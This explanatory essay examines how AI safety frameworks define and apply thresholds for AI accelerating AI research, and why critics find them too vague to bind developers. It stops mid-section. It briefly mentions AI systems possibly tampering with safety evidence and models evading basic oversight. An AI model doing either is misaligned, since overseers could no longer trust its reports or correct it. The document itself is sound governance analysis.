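# The vagueness of AI research acceleration thresholds

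## What acceleration thresholds say and what they trigger

A company crosses an acceleration threshold when AI speeds up AI progress by an amount stated or described in the company's safety policy or in a law. The best-known threshold is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It ties a set of safeguards to the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. But AI progress has no agreed unit, and nobody can rerun a year of research without the AI tools, so it is unclear how anyone would know that the pace had doubled.

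In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its AI research acceleration threshold had been met. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A few days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence, most of it redacted by Anthropic, could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

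AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that improves AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments and analyzing the results. People worry about the loop this creates, in which a better model does the work better, so the next model arrives sooner and does the work better still. The loop might keep accelerating, or it might level off because something AI can't speed up, such as the supply of chips, limits the rest of the work.

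The companies give different reasons for tracking AI research acceleration. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including loss of control of the AI system itself, could emerge faster than the company's current practices can catch them. Anthropic is concerned that fast AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers on its list, including novel biological weapons. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, much of the reasoning is about theft, since whoever stole a model that speeds up AI research could use it to build stronger ones.

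Leaders of these companies have voiced the worry too. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating its research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, at the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of that acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing human researchers.

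Most acceleration thresholds appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. In these frameworks, a company typically commits to having certain safeguards in place if its models reach a given capability. Most of the capabilities are things a model could do for a user, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon, and testers can check for them by giving the model tasks. Acceleration thresholds are unusual because they concern the speed of a whole research enterprise, in which the model is one input alongside staff, chips and money, so no test of the model can settle whether the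 threshold has been met.

### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

Suppose a company announces that AI has made its progress twice as fast. It could mean at least three things, and they come apart easily. (The numbers in these examples are invented.)

It could mean the rate of progress, which is how fast the capabilities of the best models improve. If the best models used to gain 10 points a year on some broad index of capability and now gain 20, the rate has doubled. That could happen without any contribution from AI, for example if the company bought a lot more chips.

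It could mean researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time. Take a ten-week project: five weeks of coding and analysis, five weeks of waiting for training runs to finish. An AI assistant that doubles the researcher's speed cuts the coding and analysis to two and a half weeks, so the project takes seven and a half. The uplift is 2, but the project goes only a third faster. Even an assistant that cut the human work to nothing would leave the five weeks of waiting, which means that here an infinite uplift buys exactly one doubling. (Real researchers run several projects at once and don't sit idle, so the gap is usually smaller than this. It doesn't vanish.)

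Or it could mean progress compared with a counterfactual world without AI help, which people can estimate but not observe. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year in the past and 10 points again this year, but would have risen only 5 this year without AI tools because the easy ideas had run out. Then AI has doubled progress relative to the counterfactual, even though the measured rate has not changed.

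Anthropic had to choose publicly between these readings twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that the version it had issued in February could mean a doubling of either aggregate AI capabilities progress or researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant aggregate progress. In July, it rejected the counterfactual reading by specifying that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if the company estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

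Anthropic's reason for the July change is that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there is a strong case for expecting progress to continue at a similar rate rather than take off. This argument is sound only while the slowdown continues to offset AI's contribution. If a chip shortage were masking a large AI contribution and then ended, the measured rate of progress would jump, and the company would learn late about a contribution it had already estimated. Anthropic concedes in the same entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

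### Anthropic's current wording

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The threshold is called "Automated R&D in key domains" and in principle covers AI and other fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. The company currently evaluates only AI research, because today's systems are probably strongest there and because it finds that domain easier to assess. The threshold can be crossed in two ways.

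One way Anthropic can cross its threshold is by determining that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all of their work for up to $5 billion would count. The cost condition is generous, but full substitution is a strict requirement. A model that did nearly everything but left people to decide which directions to pursue would not meet it, however much it sped up the company's work.

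The other is "dramatic acceleration". It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest extended rate it has actually seen without them. ("Extended" means over at least three model generations. The policy's wording leaves it a little unclear whether "without significant AI contributions" applies to both rates, but it would make little sense otherwise.) The threshold is therefore twice whichever rate is higher. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 index points a year. If the company would expect 12 this year without AI because it has more chips, the threshold is 24. If it would expect only 5, the threshold is still 20.

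It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which favors caution because Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI caused the doubling before it treats the threshold as crossed. The word "expect" also favors caution because it lets the company treat the threshold as crossed based on a forecast, as it did in November.

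A doubled rate is also a larger increase than it sounds, because AI developers measure growth in multiples. Anthropic defines doubling as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In its example, training compute grows threefold in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute (training compute times the gain from better algorithms) grows ninefold. A quick reading might suggest that doubling this rate gives 18-fold growth in a year, but two years of ninefold growth multiply to roughly 81-fold.

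Suppose, in the same example, that AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms but does nothing for the supply of chips. Compute still grows threefold, so algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Under these assumptions, doubling the overall rate of progress requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress. This is one reason Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress.

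### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, which is old for this field, but it remains in force. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document about legal compliance, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In September it applied the framework again and concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of capability in cybersecurity, another of the framework's categories.

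OpenAI sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. High describes researcher uplift by comparison to a human assistant rather than as a numerical multiplier.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, for which it gives two indicators. The leading indicator, which should appear before the rate of progress changes, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that a model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and OpenAI can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its reasoning model o1 to the later o3, sped up to four weeks, which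 implies that the step would ordinarily take about twenty weeks. At the faster pace, a company would get through about four generations in four months.

OpenAI's lagging threshold for Critical is five times the pace of a fixed year, while Anthropic's threshold is twice a baseline that the company partly has to estimate. OpenAI also requires the speed to be sustained, and it has no provision for treating the threshold as crossed based on a forecast. Anthropic could therefore cross its threshold at a pace that would leave OpenAI well short of Critical, though very possibly past High.

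Google DeepMind's framework, revised on April 17, 2026, also has two thresholds. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when the company has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The framework doesn't give a multiplier for the acceleration or say which period counts as "historical". The higher threshold, "ML R&D automation level 1", is much closer to Anthropic's replacement test. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. This cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which would count a replacement at five times the cost. The April revision added a class of lower warning levels, but none for acceleration; the one in this area concerns whether a model can evade basic oversight.

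Google allows itself to judge these two thresholds partly from its own record of how much AI is speeding up its work, because it reasonably expects that no one will put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. With weapons, by contrast, an evaluator has to worry that some outsider will work harder than the evaluator did to draw out a model's abilities. Google's record is probably the best evidence available, and the company holds it internally.

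### What crossing the line obliges a company to do

On paper, OpenAI commits to the most severe consequence. At High, the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement is security controls that meet its High standard. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It has not yet specified them, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects to this, among other things. Without a Critical standard, OpenAI would have to halt unconditionally when it crossed the threshold, but it could then write the standard that would let it resume. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

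Google recommends "security level 3" for models that reach its acceleration line and level 4 for those that reach its automation line, on a scale modeled on one from the research institute RAND. Level 4 would protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by states. Google presents these levels as what the whole field should adopt, and it may settle for less if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. Before Google releases a model past either line, or puts it to high-risk use inside the company, it does require a governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). Further development doesn't require this review. If such a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with, the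 company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plan from its recommendations for the whole industry. The demanding material is in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. They call for any developer past the threshold to make a strong argument that no user, including a team backed by a top-tier state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This probably means security around RAND's level 4. The developer should argue the same for malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should also argue that the models themselves have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by this stage be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so developers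 should consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

Its own plan is more modest:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and have AI search them for threats from people or from AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- get its internal testers to the point where they find more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty program do;
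- report on all this in its Risk Reports, the public assessments it issues every three to six months, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic began or finished much of this work before it declared the threshold met, so for that work the threshold is more a deadline than a trigger. The details come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with their own dates, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed the red-teaming goal on October 6, about a month before it declared the threshold met.

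Crossing the threshold changes the rules on outside review. Under the detailed rules, review is automatic only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The summary in the table omits these conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The reviewers then see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic must then arrange one, though it may be private.

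None of this stops development. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but the company dropped that in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, part of its justification was that burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. That is a fair point about any such threshold, including the one that triggers OpenAI's halt, and the incentive grows as the consequences become more burdensome.

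Anthropic's remaining commitments are two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some rival has weak safeguards, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one does. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation it is in. Outside the two cases, it writes that it would "strongly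 consider" a pause to make its models safer, but it does not commit to one.

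## The case for a threshold on the pace of progress

Defenders of acceleration thresholds point out that safety work takes time. A company has to find out what a new model can do, build filters and monitoring around it, and protect it from theft. Much of this work can't be sped up just because the next model arrives sooner. AI can help with safety work too, but it can't shorten a laboratory trial. Anthropic gave this reason when it first added an AI research threshold to its policy in October 2024. It said that AI that reached the threshold could bring rapid, unpredictable advances, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks".

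Anthropic's testing schedule from that time shows how faster progress would leave less time for testing. The company planned a full round of tests whenever a model had gained a factor of four in effective compute since the last round, or after six months of smaller improvements. It estimated that training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year and that algorithms were becoming 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, these made effective compute grow nearly twelvefold a year, so a fourfold gain took a little under seven months. At twice the pace, it would take about three and a half. Anthropic had just dropped a three-month interval because it kept teams busy running tests when they should have been improving them. Doubling the pace would have roughly restored that interval, with more capable models to test.

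Some studies can't keep up with AI progress even at its ordinary pace. In February 2026, Anthropic described an extensive laboratory trial it had supported to learn whether its models raise biological risks. It wrote that by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

Faster progress also shortens the warning time for dangers that nobody has listed yet. And the acceleration may compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if it does, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Compounding is far from certain, and a single doubling doesn't establish it. But if it happens, a company that notices the doubling late has very little time to react.

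### Speed before replacement

Defenders of pace thresholds argue that waiting for a model that can replace a researcher could mean acting too late, because partial automation can speed up research a great deal on its own. If AI does half of all research work instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research goes ten times as fast. In both cases, the AI still can't replace any researcher as long as every researcher's job includes some of the remaining work.

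Research work is only one input to progress, so speeding it up has a smaller effect on the overall pace. In 2024, Anthropic put past growth in effective compute at about 35-fold a year: the 4.2 from training compute, the 2.8 from algorithms, and a further factor of 3 from refinements made after the main training. Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that, on those figures, AI that did not increase the supply of chips would have to make the other two kinds of progress 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. If those two kinds of progress rose in proportion to research work, AI would have to take over about 63% of that work. That assumption is generous, because experiments also need chips. Still, the pace could plausibly double while AI continued to fall short on a test for replacing researchers.

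Something like this may have happened in 2026. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the assessment's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI. Yet Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met its threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain, as Zinner reports. One way to meet the threshold is to be able to replace the whole research staff, so the company evidently didn't think Mythos 5.2 could do that. (It may have been using a stronger unreleased model, so the case isn't airtight.)

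### Tests that go out of date

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that reached a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning the ability to survive and copy themselves without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't require the stronger safeguards. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, saying that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

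By early 2026, models had become so good at most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one. At the time, Anthropic still had a task-based threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and it had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. It decided that the model had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

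A threshold on pace stays useful for longer, because each new model can be compared with the last. This advantage is only partial, since someone still has to estimate the pace from benchmark scores, and benchmarks saturate too.

### Acting on a forecast

When progress accelerates, measurements of its pace lag behind the actual pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress runs at its usual rate until January and the rate then doubles every six months. By the end of June, progress is twice as fast as before. But a company waiting to see two years' worth of progress at the old rate within twelve months won't see it until about December 10, when progress is running at 3.7 times the old rate. Stein-Perlman made the general point in 2024 that if you wait to observe a given yearly rate, the current rate will already be higher.

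This is the reason for letting a company act on what it expects. Anthropic's policy has allowed this since 2024, when the wording covered growth that the company "observed or projected". A wrong forecast does little harm if it leads the company to finish its security projects a few months early.

### Karnofsky's defense of flexible policies

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and later led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. His defense of that version is more about safety policies in general than the acceleration threshold, but it explains much of how the threshold now works.

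Karnofsky thinks rigid commitments are risky when nobody can be confident that they are good ones. They can lead a company to take the wrong actions, or very burdensome actions that reduce risk only a little, which then discredits the whole approach. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible for a given burden on the business. Some of Anthropic's older commitments worked well by this standard. The requirement to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons led many departments to cooperate on something he thinks they would not otherwise have achieved. He credits this to the target being ambitious but achievable.

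By contrast, people at Anthropic generally understood the commitments attached to dramatic acceleration to mean protecting the models from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He didn't think it would be a good idea for Anthropic to pause on its own. He also shared the worry that such commitments push a company to argue that its models are below the threshold. Under Version 3.0, therefore, crossing a threshold no longer required the company to meet a fixed standard.

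Karnofsky concedes that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing, and that these policies depend on people inside the company taking them seriously. He also concedes that the threshold for requiring outside review should ideally come somewhat earlier. It comes later partly because the drafters chose to spend their limited time on other things.

Stein-Perlman moved partway toward this view. He had complained that Anthropic's 2024 security standard was too vague but later changed his mind because nobody yet knew which specific measures would be best. He added that strong versions of such flexible commitments need outside auditing.

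These are good arguments for flexible safeguards, but they don't show that the threshold itself should be vague. A company could define the threshold precisely and attach mild consequences to crossing it. Milder consequences should make a precise threshold easier to accept.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has kept the basic idea, two years of progress in one, since October 2024. What counts as progress, and what the company compares it with, have changed several times. (Versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 left the threshold alone.)

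| Version | What has to double its pace | Compared with | Is a forecast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 | Yes |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Same | Yes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "AI progress" | 2018 to 2024 | Unclear: the test is what a model "could" do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Yes |
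| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | That rate and the fastest extended rate actually observed without them | Yes |

Only the first version, which referred to "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", had its own number. Growth of 35-fold a year for two years multiplies to 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. So the company would have crossed the threshold if effective compute grew, or seemed likely to grow, about 1,000-fold in a year.

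The threshold of 1,225 was uncertain, partly because nobody can observe effective compute directly. As Stein-Perlman noted, people infer it from benchmark scores, and the inference is noisy. He also suspected that the factor of 3 for refinements after training, which Anthropic called an informal estimate, was too high. The threshold was the square of the baseline yearly growth, so squaring magnified any error in the baseline. If the true factor had been 2, the yearly growth would have been about 24-fold and the threshold about 550.

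In March 2025, Anthropic kept this definition and its number but separated it from the entry-level-researcher threshold, which had been part of the same entry. It said the change would clarify which capabilities needed safeguards beyond the existing plans. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need security against non-state thieves, while one that caused dramatic acceleration would need, at a minimum, security against states as well. The company evidently considered acceleration more serious.

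In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped both the entry-level threshold and the compute figure. Its new working definition described a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said in its announcement that it made the rewrite because capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the highest safeguards alone. It did not explain why it had removed the compute figure.

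In April, after readers pointed out that the new sentence was ambiguous, Anthropic chose aggregate capabilities as the measure rather than researchers' productivity. But it also replaced the fixed historical baseline with an estimate of what progress would have been without AI, required that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and added full replacement of the research staff as a separate way to cross the threshold.

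On its web page, Anthropic called these changes minor updates that did not significantly change the substance of the policy, and mentioned only the choice between capabilities and productivity. In the changelog, Anthropic also said that it didn't see the changes as significant, but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". The changelog is more accurate, because replacing a historical average with an estimate of a world without AI changes what the company has to measure, even if its intent stayed the same.

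The July revision, which came out of further discussion, specified that the threshold can't be crossed while overall progress is constant or slowing, and added the second baseline. It also replaced the April requirement that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration with a requirement that this seem likely, a change the changelog doesn't single out.

Defenders can fairly describe these changes as a company working out what it meant. Most of the later ones addressed a specific problem that someone had raised, and the April and July versions come closer to describing the runaway loop that Anthropic fears. They are also harder to apply, because since April 2026 the calculation has required an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. In 2024 an outsider could have attempted the calculation from public estimates.

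### The right worry and a hard trigger

The pace of AI progress is close to the danger people worry about, but it may make a poor trigger because even people with good access to information disagree about how fast it is. In this respect it is more like the flames in a house fire than the smoke. People fear the flames, but household alarms usually detect smoke because it comes early and is easy to detect.

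The events of November 2026 illustrate this. The range Mowshowitz reports, 1.3 to 3, has the threshold of 2 near its middle. In the first week of the month, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about the evidence.

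Defenders can reply that the alternatives are no clearer. Anthropic found the same ambiguity with biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Defenders can also argue that the wording on pace favors caution, because it lets a company act before anyone settles how to measure the pace, as Anthropic did on November 10.

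The warning may also have come in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed what METR called the early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. If a warning can come months late and still precede the danger, the threshold has some margin for error. But this is only one case, and the margin shrinks as progress speeds up.

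The reply is weakest on the role of expectation, because Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be in its forecast or how far ahead it should look. That vagueness suits a company that wants to act early, but it gives outsiders little basis for objecting if a company would rather wait. Anthropic admits that the threshold is hard to put into practice, and since February 2026 its policy has included a note that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, which would trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

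## The case that these thresholds are too vague to bind a developer

A threshold binds a company only if some possible evidence would require the company, under its own policy, to declare the threshold crossed. Critics argue that acceleration thresholds barely pass this test, because for a wide range of evidence a company could decide either way and still claim to have followed its policy.

The complaint goes back at least to October 2024, when Anthropic introduced its acceleration threshold. Under the company's 2023 policy, a model triggered stronger safeguards if it passed at least half of a set of tasks on autonomy. The 2024 policy instead required a written report on the model's capabilities and left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy). Critics on AI safety forums objected that Anthropic had replaced a test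 result with an opaque internal judgment, made by people with a strong incentive to release models.

One of the critics retracted the claims that the 2023 policy had fixed its tests in advance and that the 2024 policy left everything to the executives. The 2023 tasks were only placeholders, and the executives in 2024 approved or rejected a case that staff had already made. The critic still maintained that the 2023 policy had at least aimed at a trigger outsiders could recognize, but suspected that the decision had always depended on judgment.

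The February 2026 rewrite drew a harsher response from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. "Precise language becomes vague language, throughout", he wrote. He thought that, from an outsider's perspective, the older safety levels were mainly meant to bind Anthropic, or at least to make it admit when it had broken a promise. The new version relied on flexible "strong arguments" for safety, and Anthropic could change the text at any time, so everything depended on trusting the company. "They decide what is a good argument", he wrote. That remark is about safeguards, but Anthropic also decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

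Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than GovAI, were fairly positive overall about the same rewrite. They still complained that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They wrote that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until independent reviewers are better established.

Other companies face the same complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated twelve companies' policies for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy, in a version that predates its 2026 rewrite, scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. The paper concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether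 it kept its promises. It acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

By the middle of 2026, the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns that if one company adopts a trigger that is weaker or harder to check, its rivals come under pressure to match it, and all of them can still claim similar safety commitments.

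### Four different faults

These critics are complaining about several different things, and fixing one of them may do nothing for the rest.

The wording of Anthropic's February 2026 threshold has at least three possible readings. It could be about capabilities, researchers' productivity, or how much the model would have sped things up if researchers had had it between 2018 and 2024. Mowshowitz seems to have taken it the third way. He reported that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it would have provided a speed-up of about 9%, while GPT-5.4-Pro estimated about 30%, and he guessed that the truth was higher.

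A company can fix this kind of fault by rewriting the sentence, as Anthropic did in April, though some ambiguity can easily remain. The 2024 threshold concerned the world's most capable model. The current one concerns "AI aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic doesn't specify whether that means its own models or everyone's. If a rival doubled its pace and Anthropic didn't, the threshold could be met under one reading but not the other.

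Other wording has one clear meaning but no sharp boundary. Google's acceleration threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating". A tenfold increase would clearly qualify and a 1% increase clearly would not, but there is no obvious point between them where an increase becomes substantial. Stelling and colleagues make the same criticism of thresholds that refer to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful.

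The thresholds can also depend on quantities that nobody can observe, such as how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fastest progress before AI contributed much was 8 points a year on some index, and that this year's figure is 18. Staff who think progress without AI would still have been 8 put Anthropic's threshold at 16 and conclude that the pace is high enough. Staff who think new chips alone would have raised progress to 12 put the threshold at 24 and conclude that the company is well short. The two groups disagree even though both define the threshold as exactly twice the rate of progress without AI.

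The developer also decides whether a threshold has been met, and it has a stake in the answer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An outside reviewer checks the company's adherence about once a year, but assesses "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside review of Risk Reports is triggered automatically when Anthropic concludes that a model is past the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that the model is below, that doesn't trigger the review that might have caught the mistake.

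Anthropic largely accepts this last criticism. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate.

A number such as "2x" fixes only the lack of a sharp boundary. It doesn't specify what to count, make the counterfactual observable or change who decides. Stelling and colleagues rightly single out OpenAI's threshold of progress in one fifth of the usual time as a rare quantitative threshold, but it has the same limits. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide which future improvement counts as equivalent to the step from o1 to o3, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

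### Two companies that both comply

Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration is one long sentence. Imagine two companies that have both adopted it word for word and are looking at the same evidence. One is cautious and the other is permissive. (All the numbers below are invented.)

Each company has to "observe or expect" doubled progress. Suppose forecasters at both companies estimate a 20% chance that the pace will double within three months, a 45% chance within six months and a 70% chance within a year. The cautious company looks a year ahead, treats 70% as an expectation and moves on to the other conditions. The permissive company looks six months ahead, notes that a doubling is slightly less likely than not, and stops there. The policy sets no time horizon or level of confidence, so neither company has broken it.

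Companies also have discretion in how they judge observed progress. The permissive company waits for a full year of data, while the cautious one acts after three fast months. Their baselines can differ too, because one of the two comparison rates is the fastest that lasted "at least three model generations", and each company decides what counts as a generation. If three minor releases in one exceptional year count as three generations, the fastest past rate might be 14 points a year, which puts the threshold at 28. If only major releases count, the company averages the exceptional year with slower ones, so the rate might be 10 and the threshold 20.

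Suppose the two companies agree that the pace has doubled. The threshold also requires it to be "plausible" that automation was substantially responsible. The cautious company considers the AI explanation plausible because it can't rule it out. The permissive one decides that the explanation is possible but less convincing than its rivals, and so not plausible. That reading strains the ordinary meaning of "plausible", but a little earlier in the same entry, Anthropic describes the acceleration as happening "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D", and "likely" is a stricter standard. The more detailed sentence presumably takes priority, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides if there is any doubt.

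The companies may also disagree about "substantially attributable". Say progress has risen from 10 points a year to 20, and staff trace 6 of the extra points to a design by a human team and 4 to engineering by AI systems. The cautious company thinks 40% is substantial, while the permissive one thinks the human idea was the real cause. Even if they agreed on the shares, they could disagree about whether the AI share counts as automation, because the policy contrasts automation with "general productivity", and an AI assistant that makes every engineer faster could reasonably count as either.

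A company already has to estimate AI's contribution when it works out how fast progress would have been without AI. The attribution condition then requires much the same estimate again, which gives a reluctant company a second chance to find that the contribution was too small.

The loosest condition is the last, that continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration". The permissive company can concede that AI has doubled the pace of progress and still deny that it has crossed the threshold, because it expects a shortage of chips to hold progress at the new rate. The cautious company expects better models to increase the pace further, so it declares that it has crossed. As long as the permissive company could defend its forecast, progress could run at twice the old rate for years without a crossing. The companies may also combine the conditions differently. Suppose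 both are 70% confident that the pace has doubled, 70% confident that AI was substantially responsible, and 70% confident that more acceleration will follow. The cautious company considers each condition separately and finds that each probably holds. The permissive company multiplies the probabilities, as if the conditions were independent, and gets a 34% chance that all three hold. Anthropic's wording suggests considering them separately, since "plausible" and "likely" belong to individual conditions, but it doesn't rule out multiplying.

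The sentence still has some force. If progress were running at five times the baseline and AI systems were doing nearly all the research, a company could argue little except that the acceleration was about to level off. Companies have the most leeway when the pace is near double the baseline, which is where METR's estimates put Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### Rules, standards and who applies them

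Legal scholars have a well-developed version of this argument. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, while a court settles a standard's content afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver was going too fast.

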